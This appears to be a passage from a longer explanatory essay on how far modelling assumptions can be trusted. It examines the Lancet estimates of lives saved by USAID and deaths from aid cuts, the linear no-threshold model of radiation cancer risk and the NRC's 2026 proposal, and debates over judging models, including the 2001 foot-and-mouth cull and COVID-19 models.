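Researchers usually include a separate term for every year to remove any trend common to all countries. The methods section of the study by Cavalcanti and colleagues lists terms only for four periods of crisis, such as 2008–09 and 2020–21, but its discussion section refers to fixed effects for country and year. They report that other sets of time variables gave similar results, but they did not publish their code or assembled data, so outsiders can't easily check.

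Other donors are a harder problem, because their money often goes to the same countries at the same time. *Did USAID Really Save 90 Million Lives?*, an essay in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argued that the study credited USAID with the effects of other donors' aid. Cavalcanti and colleagues wrote that a large effect for USAID doesn't mean other donors had a small one, but this doesn't answer the objection that the 15% may include those effects.

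Two comparisons suggest that the regression overstates USAID's effect. PEPFAR, the American HIV programme, has estimated that it saved more than 25 million lives by 2024, and USAID handled 60% of its bilateral HIV assistance in 2023. The regression attributes 25.5 million lives saved from HIV by 2021 to USAID alone. *Wealth redistribution policies to mitigate the impact of development assistance defunding* (2026) reports that a later study of aid from all donors linked high funding to 23% lower mortality. USAID supplied roughly a fifth of government aid, yet its estimated effect is about two thirds of the effect of all aid. This second comparison is rough because the two studies define high funding differently and USAID spent more on health than many donors did.

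Reason's most quoted argument is weaker. The essay calculates that 79 million more people would have died by 2021 if the world's death rate had stayed at its 2001 level, and concludes that USAID can't have saved 91.8 million. *The absurd Lancet estimates* (2026), a blog post, repeats the point. But an ageing population raises the death rate, which can hide medical progress. Suppose 8% of people are old and die at a rate of 50 per 1,000 a year, and the rest die at 4 per 1,000. The overall rate is 7.7. If the old become 10% of the population while medicine cuts everyone's risk by a tenth, the rate is still 7.7. Reason's method would give zero lives saved, although medicine had prevented a tenth of all deaths. So 79 million is not an upper limit on the lives USAID could have saved. The comparison is still a fair reason to doubt the estimate, since USAID was one agency among many causes of progress.

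Reason also objects that the study controls for some things that aid pays for, such as piped water. That is a flaw, but its most obvious effect is to leave out some of the deaths that aid prevented, which would make 91.8 million too low.

### An attempt to reproduce the result

An independent blogger rebuilt part of the analysis in *I tried reproducing that Lancet study about USAID cuts*, without the control variables and using total deaths at all ages. The essay in Reason says that simple regression showed no link between aid and mortality. The blogger's simplest version did find one, and it was statistically significant. The size depended on technical choices:

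| Version of the regression | Deaths in the top band, compared with the bottom band | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Bands fixed over the whole period | 14% lower | Yes |
| Bands recalculated every year | 6% lower | No |
| Fixed bands, with a model that allows death counts to vary more | 5% lower | No |

The second row is consistent with the worry about trends. When the bands move each year, a country whose aid grows in step with everyone else's stays in the same band. This removes the general growth of aid from the comparison, and the estimated effect shrinks by more than half.

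The blogger thought the original team had probably chosen its methods to get significant results. A commenter replied that a cruder analysis with no controls would naturally give a mix of significant and non-significant results. The commenter is right that this mix is not evidence of manipulation, but the results do show that the 15% figure depends on choices about which statisticians can reasonably disagree. That dependence matters more for the 14 million estimate than anyone's motives do.

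The blogger also wondered whether more deaths attracted more aid. That alone would make aid look harmful. But if donors arrive when an epidemic is at its worst, and deaths would have fallen afterwards anyway, aid could look more effective than it is.

### How much aid disappeared

The projected cut was much larger than the one that took place. *The Lancet* study described its scenario as a worst case, but headlines about 14 million deaths tended to omit this. According to the blog post *What Happened to Foreign Aid?*, the State Department took over many of USAID's remaining operations. Spending in 2025 was 23% lower than in 2024, and obligations (commitments to future spending) were 43% lower. For 2026, Congress was considering $9.4 billion for global health, compared with $12.4 billion in each of the two previous years, but this was still more than double the administration's request (HealthDay's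 *Slashed foreign aid may cost 9.4 million lives by 2030* (2026)).

The Center for Global Development (2025), a think tank in Washington, estimated deaths from the money lost and the cost of saving a life. It projected 500,000 to 1,000,000 deaths a year from the fall in spending, and 670,000 to 1,600,000 from the fall in obligations. Most of the gap between these figures and the *Lancet* study's much higher ones comes from the size of the cut. Scaling the study's 1.8 million deaths for 2025 from an 83% cut down to 23% gives about 490,000, and scaling to 43% gives about 920,000. The regression can't make this adjustment properly, because a country that drops from $20.45 to $15.75 per person stays in the top band and its projected death rate doesn't change.

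The cost of saving a life is as uncertain as the regression. The Center for Global Development's estimates for the administration's proposed 2026 budget ranged from hundreds of thousands of lives lost to more than 2.3 million, depending on the cost assumed.

The assumption that nobody replaces the money looks reasonable for other donors, since Britain, France, the Netherlands and Belgium also announced cuts, of 25% to 40%. A follow-up study covering all donors projected 9.4 million deaths by 2030 on current trends and 22.6 million under severe cuts, according to CIDRAP's *Global aid cuts could lead to 23 million deaths by 2030*. Neither study allows for the possibility that governments of poor countries will pay for some of the lost services themselves, presumably starting with those that save the most lives.

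James Macinko, a co-author of the 2025 study, said in an NPR story carried by WBHM that even the most conservative estimate was "still really significant in terms of lives lost". Lee Crawfurd of the Center for Global Development advised caution about the precise numbers but thought the overall conclusion was probably correct (Madison365's *One year on from dismantling of USAID*), which seems the most defensible position. The Center's figure for lives lost in 2025 also comes from spending data, not death records, so it can't confirm the projection.

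Direct evidence on services is patchy. Cavalcanti and colleagues cite a 2025 survey which estimated that 79 million people targeted for aid were no longer receiving it. This shows that the cuts reached people, but not how many died. Many of the affected countries record causes of death poorly, and their mortality figures are partly model estimates too.

### Testing an estimate indirectly

One indirect check is a placebo outcome, something the policy should not affect. Cavalcanti and colleagues used deaths from injuries, since aid for clinics and medicines shouldn't prevent many injuries. Those deaths were between 1% lower and 8% higher in the three higher bands than in the bottom one, and no difference was statistically significant. This makes it less likely that aid merely went to countries where everything was improving. The check can't rule out other causes that act on the same diseases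 as USAID did, such as cheaper HIV drugs or mosquito nets from other donors. Sweden was an accidental placebo test for lockdowns, and the measures model failed it because it estimated a lockdown-sized effect there, although Sweden had no lockdown.

Another check is to compare the result with one from a method that doesn't share the doubtful assumption. In a synthetic control study, researchers combine several countries that received little aid into an artificial comparison whose past mortality matches that of the aided country. One such study found that USAID funding lowered child mortality by 29 deaths per 1,000 births between 2000 and 2016. The regression's estimate of a 32% reduction, applied to the 2001 average of 74 deaths per 1,000, gives 24, so the two methods agree fairly well for children. The support is weaker for adults. Cavalcanti and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.3 million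 deaths averted among women of reproductive age in selected countries, while their own total for everyone aged five and over is 61 million. Women of that age account for only a small share of deaths, but probably a larger share of the lives saved by HIV and maternity programmes.

The cuts themselves may provide the best test. Officials in Washington made them abruptly, for reasons that had little to do with how many people were dying in Malawi or Nepal, so the confounding between need and aid is weaker than it was from 2001 to 2021. Researchers can compare countries that relied heavily on USAID with similar countries that didn't, before and after 2025. The regression predicts that child mortality would rise by 47% if aid ended completely in a country in the top band, and surveys would detect a change that large. The actual cuts were smaller, so the rise should be smaller too, and harder to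 separate from the effects of wars, epidemics and other donors' cuts.

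## Radiation and cancer: the straight line below the doses that can be measured

Ionizing radiation, such as X-rays and the gamma rays from nuclear fuel, damages DNA and can cause cancer years later. Radiation agencies must estimate this risk at doses far below any at which researchers have clearly measured harm. Most agencies take the results from high doses and draw a straight line down to zero. This is the linear no-threshold model (LNT).

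Researchers measure the dose a body absorbs in grays (Gy). Regulators use sieverts (Sv), which adjust for the type of radiation and the organs it reaches, but for gamma rays over the whole body the two are equal. People receive 2 to 3 millisieverts (mSv) a year from natural sources, and a CT scan of the abdomen adds about 10. American law allows nuclear workers up to 50 mSv a year and members of the public 1 mSv from licensed facilities. According to *Updated Mortality Analysis of SELTINE, the French Cohort of Nuclear Workers, 1968–2014*, the effect of radiation on cancer is well established above 100 milligrays (mGy), but the shape of the relationship between dose and cancer below that level is still an open question.

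### The straight line and its rivals

In the LNT model, the proportional increase in a person's cancer risk, called the excess relative risk, is a constant times the dose. If the constant is 0.5 per gray, 100 mGy raises the risk by 5%, 10 mGy raises it by 0.5% and 1 mGy by 0.05%. Every dose above zero raises the risk in the model.

The main alternatives give similar answers at high doses and different ones below. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers, meaning all cancers except those of the blood. A 5% increase on that is one percentage point, or 1,000 extra deaths among 100,000 people who each receive 100 mGy. Suppose every model agrees on this figure. At 10 mGy they can still disagree completely:

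| Model | Assumption | Extra cancer deaths per 100,000 people at 10 mGy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear no-threshold | Risk is proportional to dose | 100 |
| Upward curve | Half the risk at 100 mGy rises with the dose and half with its square | 55 |
| Threshold | No extra risk below some dose, here 20 mGy | 0 |
| Hormesis | Small doses protect against cancer | Below zero |
| Steeper at low dose | Small doses do more harm per unit, here twice as much | 200 |

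Of those 100,000 people, about 20,000 would die of solid cancer anyway, and chance alone typically moves that number by about 126 in either direction. Even if researchers followed all of them until death, they could hardly tell these models apart.

### How many people a direct test needs

A larger study makes the effect of a low dose easier to detect, because the number of extra deaths grows in proportion to the number of people, while the chance variation grows only with the square root of that number. But the number of people needed rises with the inverse square of the dose, so at a tenth of the dose researchers need about 100 times as many people to see the effect equally clearly.

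Suppose researchers compare one group that received 10 mGy with an equal group that did not, and follow both until everyone has died. Under LNT, 20.1% of the first group and 20% of the second die of solid cancer. The standard formula for the number of people in each group is:

n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ and p₁ are the two shares, 0.200 and 0.201, and the factor 7.85 gives the study an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The numerator is about 2.5 and the denominator is one millionth, so each group needs 2.5 million people.

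| Dose | Share dying of solid cancer | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mGy | 30% | 290 |
| 100 mGy | 21% | 26,000 |
| 10 mGy | 20.1% | 2.5 million |
| 1 mGy | 20.01% | 250 million |

A trial at 1 mGy would need more people than live in the United States. Even a trial that large would not be enough if the two groups differed slightly in some other way, because a larger sample reduces chance variation but not bias.

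### Survivors of the atomic bombs

The main evidence for the line comes from the Life Span Study of people who survived the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Researchers estimated each person's dose from where they had been and what had shielded them, and have tracked deaths since 1950. In 2012 Kotaro Ozasa and colleagues reported on about 86,600 survivors with estimated doses. By the end of 2003, 10,929 had died of solid cancers, roughly 500 more than expected without the radiation.

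A straight line fitted these deaths well. When Ozasa and colleagues looked for a threshold, their best estimate was zero. But the narrowest dose range starting from zero that showed a statistically significant increase was 0 to 200 mGy. The survivors' data therefore show no sign of a threshold but can't exclude a low one, even though about four fifths of the survivors received less than 100 mGy. A later analysis of cancer cases, rather than deaths, found a straight line for women and an upward curve for men, so the shape is somewhat uncertain even at moderate doses.

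The survivors are unusually informative because they include both sexes and all ages and received a wide range of doses. But they received nearly all of their radiation in an instant, while nuclear workers and neighbours of power plants receive theirs over years, which gives cells time to repair damage. To allow for this, the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations most countries follow, divides the slope of the line at low doses by a "dose and dose-rate effectiveness factor" of two. The US National Academies used 1.5. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls the right value uncertain and a matter of scientific judgement.

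### Nuclear workers

The International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS) tests the line on people who received their doses slowly. In a 2023 *BMJ* analysis, Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues combined records of 309,932 workers in France, Britain and the United States who had worn personal dosimeters. Of the 103,553 who had died, 28,089 had died of solid cancers. The death rate from solid cancers rose with cumulative dose, by 52% per gray, so a worker who had accumulated 100 mGy had a rate about 5% higher than a worker with no dose.

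*INWORKS*, a summary by Canada's nuclear regulator (CNSC), compares this with the 2022 estimate for the bomb survivors. The last row of the table comes from *Cancer mortality and incidence following external occupational radiation exposure* (Haylock, Gillies and colleagues, 2018), which analysed Britain's national registry of radiation workers.

| Study | Size | Increase in cancer death rate per gray (or sievert) |
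|---|---|---|
| Bomb survivors, 2022 | 3.1 million person-years | 44% (95% interval 35% to 54%) |
| INWORKS, 2023 | 10.7 million person-years | 52% (90% interval 27% to 77%) |
| British registry, 2018 | 167,003 workers followed for 32 years on average | 28% (90% interval 6% to 53%) |

INWORKS has more than three times as many person-years as the survivors' study, but its interval is far wider, as expected under the inverse-square rule when most doses are small. The British figure covers all cancers except leukaemia. It isn't independent evidence, because INWORKS includes workers from the same registry.

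According to BMJ Group's *Findings should inform rules on workplace protection from low-dose radiation, say researchers* (2023), Richardson and colleagues found no sign that slow exposure carried less risk per unit of dose. If slow exposure halved that risk, as the ICRP assumes, the expected slope would be about 22% per gray, just below the bottom of the INWORKS interval but well inside the British one. The comparison is rough, because the survivors' risk varies with sex and age at the bombing, but it still counts against the view that slow doses are harmless.

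Richardson and colleagues then left out doses above 100 mGy. The estimate roughly doubled, to about 1.1 per gray, and its interval widened but stayed above zero. This is the most direct evidence that risk continues below 100 mGy, and taken literally it favours a line that is steeper at low doses, though there are other possible explanations. Workers who stay in a job long enough to accumulate high doses tend to be healthier than those who leave, which would flatten the upper part of the line. Early dosimeters were also less accurate, and the estimate rose by a similar amount when the researchers included only workers hired in more recent years. The study's 309,932 workers are far too few to determine the risk at doses of a few mGy.

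### Could smoking explain it?

INWORKS had no smoking histories for most workers, so smoking could confound its results. Suppose smokers die of lung cancer at 15 times the rate of non-smokers and lung cancer causes a quarter of solid cancer deaths. If 40% of low-dose workers smoked and 42% of high-dose workers did, the high-dose group would have about 1% more solid cancer deaths even if radiation had no effect. That is as large as the effect INWORKS estimates for 20 mGy.

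The whole INWORKS result is of similar size. If the workers who died of solid cancer received 20 mGy on average, which is typical of such groups, radiation caused roughly 290 of their 28,089 deaths. A small difference in smoking between groups could produce or hide an effect of that size.

To check whether smoking had produced the trend, Richardson and colleagues repeated the analysis without deaths from lung cancer or from cancer of the pleura, the lining of the lungs, which asbestos causes. ARPANSA's *Low dose exposure to ionising radiation and cancer risk* (2023), a review by Australia's radiation protection agency, describes the same check. The estimate changed only modestly. The check is indirect because smoking also causes cancers of the throat, bladder and pancreas, but smoking has a much stronger effect on lung cancer. If it had produced the trend, most of the trend should have disappeared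 when the lung cancer deaths were excluded.

### Who accepts the line, and why

The ICRP accepts LNT mainly as a prudent basis for protection. In its 2007 recommendations, it described the epidemiological support as "considerable, although not decisive", and said that below a few tens of mSv epidemiology alone generally can't show whether there is any extra risk. Thirty years earlier, the ICRP had warned that the true risk at low doses might be lower than the line implies.

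The US National Academies made a stronger scientific claim in BEIR VII, their 2005 report on the biological effects of radiation. They concluded that the evidence, from biology as well as from atomic bomb survivors, was consistent with a straight line without a threshold. A single track of radiation through a cell can damage its DNA, and at low doses halving the dose halves the number of cells hit without changing what happens in each one. The initial damage should therefore be proportional to dose.

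The French Academy of Sciences and National Academy of Medicine rejected this reasoning in a joint report the same year. They accepted that initial damage might be proportional to dose, but argued that cells repair DNA or destroy themselves more effectively when few cells are damaged. On this view, LNT overestimates the risk below 100 mSv, especially below 10 mSv. They agreed that the line could be useful for organizing radiation protection, but objected to using it to estimate cancers from medical scans or nuclear plants.

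The dispute is about whether the body's defences work better at low doses. NRC staff argued in 2012 that they probably don't, because cancers that arise without any artificial radiation have already got past the same defences, and nothing suggests that these respond differently to tumours caused by radiation. People also receive well over 100 mSv from natural sources in a lifetime, so a threshold on lifetime dose would make little difference to the risk from an extra 10 mSv if most people pass it anyway. A threshold on the dose per day could still matter, since repair might keep up with slow exposure.

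The worker studies, most of which came out after 2005, weaken the French case at doses of tens of mGy but provide little evidence at 1 mGy. The NRC cites a 2020 analysis of studies at doses up to 100 mSv, which concluded that if a threshold exists, it is no higher than 10 mSv.

Evidence for hormesis is weaker. *Overview of Biological, Epidemiological, and Clinical Evidence of Radiation Hormesis* describes studies that found less cancer in places with more natural radiation, but notes that such places are often at high altitude, where the air is cleaner. Residents of Misasa, a Japanese spa town known for radioactive radon gas, had low cancer mortality in one study. Six years later, researchers divided the residents by the radon level in their homes and found no difference between the groups.

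In 2015 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received three petitions to abandon the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, partly on the ground that low doses are beneficial (hormesis). The petitioners wanted the NRC to double the limit for workers to 100 mSv a year and raise the public limit to the same level. The NRC refused in 2021, noting that no authoritative scientific body supported hormesis as a basis for regulation.

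### Setting limits and counting deaths

The linear no-threshold (LNT) model has a practical advantage over its rivals for setting limits. Under a straight line, 1 mSv adds the same absolute risk whatever dose a person has already received, so an employer can add up doses. With a threshold, the risk from the next 1 mSv would depend on all earlier doses, including those from hospital scans the employer doesn't know about. If the line is too steep, the limits require more protection than necessary.

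Multiplying a tiny dose by a huge population and reporting the product as a number of deaths is a different matter. In 2006 Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues estimated that fallout from the Chernobyl reactor accident would cause about 16,000 cancer deaths in Europe by 2065. The average dose was about 0.5 mSv. The ICRP's rounded risk is 5% per sievert, half the slope in the earlier example because the ICRP corrects for low doses. Multiplying 570 million people by 0.0005 Sv and 5% per sievert gives about 14,000 deaths, close to the published figure.

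Nobody could confirm an estimate of 16,000 deaths from death records, because more than 100 million of the same people will die of cancer anyway. The estimate's uncertainty interval, 6,700 to 38,000, allowed for uncertainty about the slope of the line but not for the possibility that the line is wrong at these doses. IHME's early intervals for COVID-19 deaths likewise left out the possibility that the model was wrong. If radiation caused no cancer below a threshold of 10 mSv, most of the 16,000 deaths would disappear from the estimate, but a worker near the limit of 50 mSv a year would still be well above the threshold.

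The ICRP advises against calculating deaths from trivial individual doses in this way. The advice is sensible but can easily mislead, because leaving out the calculation does not show that there are no deaths. If LNT is right, these deaths will happen even though no one will be able to identify them. A reasonable statement about Chernobyl would give the estimate under LNT, add that the true figure could be far lower, and report the most exposed groups separately.

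### The US government reconsiders

On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which aimed to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. It directed the NRC to reconsider LNT and the rule based on it, which requires licensees to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even below the legal limits. It also directed the NRC to consider fixed limits below which a plant would not have to do more. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that the order criticized LNT as lacking a "sound scientific basis".

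The NRC announced its proposal on 1 July 2026. It kept the linear model, calling it the most appropriate one available, and found no scientific consensus on a threshold for cancer that could be used to set a fixed limit. But it proposed to remove ALARA from its regulations and replace it with a "graded approach", in which stated dose levels below the limits would trigger specific protective measures.

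The NRC reasoned that the trouble lay in how plants and inspectors applied the model. Under LNT every reduction in dose has some benefit, and the NRC says this led in practice to an expectation that plants would make any reduction they could. LNT itself doesn't require that. At 5% per sievert, sparing one worker 1 mSv lowers that worker's chance of a fatal cancer by 1 in 20,000. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the reduction is worth $500, and a plant that would have to spend $5,000 on it can reasonably decline. The NRC reports that plants generally spend significantly more per unit of dose avoided than the value the agency itself publishes. That supports setting a clear point at which plants can stop reducing doses, but it is a poor reason to blame the model.

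The savings look small compared with the claims about them. In its draft analysis, the NRC estimated them at about $9.5 million a year for the whole industry and roughly $1 million for regulators. It acknowledged that it couldn't quantify every benefit, but these figures aren't evidence that ALARA is what holds back nuclear construction.

The general dose limits would stay the same, but operators could apply for higher public limits in particular cases, and workers could exceed some annual limits under multi-year caps. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, accused the NRC of bending to political pressure while confirming the science behind LNT (*NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk*, 2026). Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, noted that people near nuclear sites could receive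 higher doses than they do now.

How much this matters depends on whether employers let doses rise, which the proposal would allow but not require. A worker who receives 1 mSv a year for 30 years accumulates 30 mSv and, at the ICRP's figure, an extra risk of fatal cancer of 0.15%. At 10 mSv a year, still far below the limit, the extra risk is 1.5% and the total dose is 300 mSv, well inside the range where cancer risk is established. The case for keeping doses down therefore depends little on the disputed part of the line for long-serving workers, but almost entirely on that part for neighbours of a plant, who receive a fraction of 1 mSv a year.

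The Department of Energy, which sets the rules for its own nuclear sites, had already dropped ALARA in January 2026 without adopting a direct replacement, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The NRC took comments on its proposal until 31 August and must answer the significant ones before it issues a final rule. It had apparently not issued one by late October. On 22 October it finalized a different rule, on using test data from government reactor projects. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026) describes that rule as the first major change to the NRC's reactor regulations under the order.

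## How critics and practitioners decide whether an assumption is acceptable

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) accepts the assumption that cancer risk rises linearly with radiation dose for setting exposure limits, but advises against using it to estimate deaths from tiny doses, although the assumption is equally doubtful in both uses. So whether an assumption is acceptable depends on more than whether it is true, and philosophers and modellers have long disagreed about what else should matter.

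### Judging a model by its predictions

The economist Milton Friedman took the most permissive view, arguing in a 1953 essay that economists should judge a theory by how well it predicts what it is meant to explain, however unrealistic its assumptions are. He reasoned that every useful theory leaves out almost all detail, so anyone can call its assumptions false.

In the CDC's influenza forecasting contest, models that simply extend past counts have done about as well as models that represent people infecting one another. A hospital that only wants to know next week's admissions therefore has no reason to prefer the more realistic models.

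The difficulty comes when people use a model under untested conditions. *Scientific Models and Decision-Making* (Winsberg and Harvard, 2024) compares weather models with climate models. Weather forecasters soon learn whether they were right, and they can check that it rains on about 70% of the days they gave a 70% chance. Climate modellers can evaluate a model only about once a decade, and they want to know what will happen under conditions nobody has seen. They therefore also examine how closely the model's equations follow established physics and how much its results change when they vary uncertain inputs.

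Forecasting next week's deaths in an epidemic is like forecasting the weather, while estimating what a school closure would do to a new disease is closer to projecting the climate. Success at one is little evidence of success at the other. In Norwich, models with an R0 of 23 and of 6.5 both fitted the same curve of smallpox deaths, but they would imply very different vaccination campaigns. Under Friedman's rule, a model for choosing a policy would have to predict the effects of policies, and officials can rarely observe those effects in time to test it.

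### Agreement between models

In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins suggested another test, which was to build several models with different simplifications and trust the results they share, because "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Modellers call such results robust. The rubella warning passed this test because it held under every contact pattern that modellers tried.

The important word in Levins's phrase is "independent". Suppose three teams each have a 20% chance of wrongly recommending a policy. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will be wrong less than 1% of the time. But if all three rely on the same assumption, which has a 15% chance of being false and would mislead every team if it were, all three will be wrong at least 15% of the time. Adding a fourth model with the same assumption would do almost nothing to reduce that risk.

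### Foot-and-mouth disease in 2001

Foot-and-mouth disease is a very infectious viral illness of cattle, sheep and pigs. Laboratory staff confirmed it in Britain on 20 February 2001, when it had already reached at least 57 farms, according to Sumption, Knight-Jones and colleagues (2020) in *Parallels, differences and lessons*. The government banned livestock movements three days later. Vets followed the traditional method of slaughtering infected herds and any animals known to have had contact with them.

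A month later, several teams of modellers advising the government had concluded that the traditional method was not enough and that killing the animals on neighbouring farms as well would save livestock overall. Roy Anderson of Imperial College London said on television on 21 March that infections would not peak for many weeks. On 23 March the government's chief scientific adviser, David King, announced a faster and much larger cull, in which vets would kill the animals on infected farms within 24 hours and those on all neighbouring farms within 48. Vets eventually slaughtered animals on about 8,570 farms as a precaution, compared with 2,026 farms that officials classed as infected. Estimates of the number of animals killed range from about six million to ten million, depending partly on whether they include young animals and those killed for welfare reasons.

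Many veterinarians were appalled, and the strongest objections came from Donaldson (2016), who had run the Pirbright laboratory and sat on the government's science group. His *Lessons to be learned from foot-and-mouth outbreaks* says that the Imperial model ignored which species a farm kept, although species differ greatly in how much virus they give off and how much it takes to infect them. The model also assumed that the virus infected a whole herd at once and that the animals gave off as much virus as possible until they were killed, which would make an undetected infection next door look far more dangerous than it was. Mansley, Donaldson and colleagues (2011), in *Destructive tension*, add that the models used data from dissimilar epidemics and inaccurate livestock numbers. *Use and abuse of mathematical models*, by other critics, called the models "unvalidated".

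The complaint about species doesn't apply to every model. Matt Keeling and colleagues let cattle and sheep differ in how readily they caught and spread the virus, and their model also supported the cull. But like the other model, it treated each farm as a single unit that was either infectious or not, on the grounds that the virus moves quickly through a herd. The agreement between the two models was therefore good evidence that ignoring species had not produced the result, but it didn't test the assumption of instant infection.

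For *Wrong, but Useful* (2013), Christley, Mort and colleagues interviewed modellers and officials about the epidemic. One modeller said the farm database placed some farms in the North Sea. Another worried that the models might "all share the same inaccuracy", and a third said the groups worked closely together and that there was "no rogue group". The paper also cites a review by Haydon and colleagues, which pointed out that all the models considered only a narrow range of policies. The groups' agreement therefore couldn't show that mass culling was the only good option.

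Later reconstructions suggest that new infections peaked between 19 and 21 March, before the neighbour cull began on 27 or 29 March, so the cull can't have caused the initial decline. King had shown Parliament a graph in which the model's curve with the cull ran close to the later case counts, and had said "the prediction was not too bad". But part of the decline that the model attributed to the cull had started before the cull began.

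This doesn't prove that the cull was useless, since it could have sped up a slow decline. If each infected farm infects Re others, and Re is below 1, one infected farm leads to 1/(1 − Re) infected farms in total, counting itself. Suppose Re was already 0.9, and culling the animals on four healthy neighbouring farms for each infected one lowered it to 0.7. Without the cull, each infected farm leads to 10 farms losing their animals. With it, only 3.3 farms are infected, but about 17 lose their animals when the neighbours are included, so the cull does more harm than good. If Re would have been 0.95 without the cull and still 0.7 with it, 20 farms would lose their animals without the cull and 17 with it, so the cull is worth it. In late March 2001 nobody could measure Re precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

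The modellers' later work defends the neighbour cull. Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues (2009), in *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease*, simulated the epidemic with and without the cull. Fewer farms lost animals with it, even when the simulation copied what vets did in 2001, which was mostly to kill animals on the neighbouring farms at lowest risk. They also found that the best policy depends on how far and how easily the virus travels and how densely farms are packed. The study is careful, but its model was developed from one of the 2001 models, so its results don't rebut critics who reject that model's assumptions.

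A better test was to check the model against individual farms. In *Accuracy of models for the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic*, Tildesley, Deardon and colleagues (2008) did this with a model they had fitted only to regional totals, without using the identity of the infected farms. On average, a simulation correctly identified 230 of the 1,958 farms that reported infection, or 12%, whereas picking as many farms at random would have found about 22. The match between two runs of the same model was only 13.5%, so the model predicted the real epidemic almost as well as it predicted another of its own runs. The remaining mismatch was largely due to chance, and *The performance of approximations of farm contiguity* adds that the model's uniform landscape, without rivers or hills, probably contributed.

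In Cumbria, the worst-hit county, the model was much less useful for identifying which farms would report infection. The odds that it named a farm were only about twice as high for farms that reported infection as for farms that didn't. It was also far worse at predicting which farms vets would cull than at predicting culls in its own simulations. Tildesley and colleagues attribute this gap to officials deciding case by case.

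So the model described reasonably well where the virus went. That is an achievement, and it answers the charge that nobody had validated such models, though only seven years later. But the government needed to know what would happen without the cull, which comparing farms in the one epidemic that took place can't show. The data were also flawed, since laboratories tested samples from 1,720 of the farms classed as infected and could not confirm the virus or antibodies in 23% of them.

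### Good enough for what?

Winsberg and Harvard, like the philosopher Wendy Parker in a 2020 paper, judge a model by its adequacy for purpose. They compare models to a subway map, which is still useful if it gets distances wrong, but would mislead passengers about where they can change trains if it showed two separate stations as one dot. They also describe a climate model that treats the Earth as a plain black ball in sunlight. It gives a temperature of −18°C, when the real figure is about 15°C, but it still explains well why the Earth has a stable temperature, because the planet warms or cools until it gives off as much energy as it receives.

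Winsberg and Harvard accept the SIR model as an explanation of why epidemics end and why infections continue past the herd immunity threshold, but they object to how the biologist Carl Bergstrom used a closely related model in April 2020. Bergstrom calculated that a 30-day lockdown around the peak would cut the share of people infected from 90% to 70%. At those rates, if the virus killed 2% of those infected, about 19 million people in India would still die, but the lockdown would save more than five million lives.

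The arithmetic is right for the model, but the inputs were not good enough to support a claim about India. At a fatality rate of 0.5%, the five million falls to about 1.3 million. The 20-point gain also requires the lockdown to come at the right moment, in a population that mixes evenly and otherwise behaves as normal.

Winsberg and Harvard are less convincing about an article that Bergstrom and the biostatistician Natalie Dean published in the *New York Times* that May. Its main claim was that reaching herd immunity without a vaccine would kill enormous numbers of people. Winsberg and Harvard correctly say that nothing like the article's graph happened anywhere, but the main claim depends on far fewer assumptions than the graph does. If 40% of Americans caught the virus and 0.5% of those infected died, about 660,000 people would die. The simple model was adequate for predicting a huge toll,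 but not its timing.

People can undermine the adequacy-for-purpose standard by changing the purpose afterwards. They can present a number as a prediction, then call it an illustration once it turns out wrong. They can also start with an illustration and later treat it as a prediction. Christley and colleagues found that scientists described models cautiously among themselves and much more firmly to politicians. One modeller called it "very dangerous" to tell a policymaker that you don't believe your model. Some officials wanted a model mainly to support a decision they had already made, and in those cases paid less attention to its uncertainty. The standard works only if modellers say in advance what the model is for, how accurate it has to be, and what result would count against it.

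### A new model for each epidemic?

Northcott (2022), in *Pandemic Modeling, Good and Bad*, argues more radically that no general "master model" of epidemics can work, because how long people put up with restrictions and what border controls achieve vary between places and over time. Astronomers can apply the same law of gravity to every moon, including a newly discovered one, because gravity works the same way everywhere. Northcott compares epidemics instead to a toy moon that a child carries on a string around a toy planet. After two orbits the child may do two more, get bored or start another game, and predicting which requires knowing about that child and that afternoon.

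Northcott uses CovidSim, the program behind Report 9, as an example of a bad model. Northcott judges that the advice to the British government based on it "carries no epistemic weight at all", because the model's predictions had not succeeded elsewhere, many of its inputs were guesses, and it left out people's own reactions.

The good example came from some of the same Imperial researchers. In December 2020, Erik Volz and colleagues asked whether the new alpha variant spread more easily than the original virus. One of their five analyses used a very simple model. If each case of the old virus infects one other person and each alpha case infects 1.5, the ratio of alpha to old cases grows by half every 6.5 days. Starting from 10% of cases, alpha would reach 36% after 26 days. The model needs only two inputs, which the researchers could estimate from other data.

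In all five analyses, alpha raised the reproduction number by 0.4 to 0.7. The team also tested another explanation, that alpha merely had a shorter incubation period. If so, its cases should have fallen faster than the old virus's wherever the epidemic was shrinking, and they didn't. The agreement among the five analyses is the kind Levins wanted, because several of them could fail for different reasons.

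Volz and colleagues studied what had already happened, nine months into the epidemic and with tens of thousands of genetic samples. In March 2020, by contrast, the government needed to know what would happen under policies that Britain had never tried. Sridhar (2020) argued at the time, in *Modelling the pandemic*, that governments have to use models for a new disease because there are no earlier outbreaks to learn from, though only as one source among many. Germany, for example, considered modelled predictions but also copied South Korea's testing and tracing.

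Northcott replies that evidence was available in March 2020, from China, Italy and earlier epidemics, but that it would have justified only very rough projections. He argues that a government should accept this rather than trust precise ones. His argument is persuasive against the detailed suppression figures in Report 9, but much weaker against the half-million projection, which is the kind of rough estimate he would allow.

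Correcting some of the errors Northcott lists would strengthen the report's main argument. Report 9 ignored the extra deaths that would follow if hospitals were full, and Northcott calculates that a fatality rate of 2% would have meant more than a million deaths. This makes the estimate of 510,000 deaths unreliable, but it gives little reason to think that letting the virus spread was safer. An assumption does less harm when correcting it would strengthen the conclusion.

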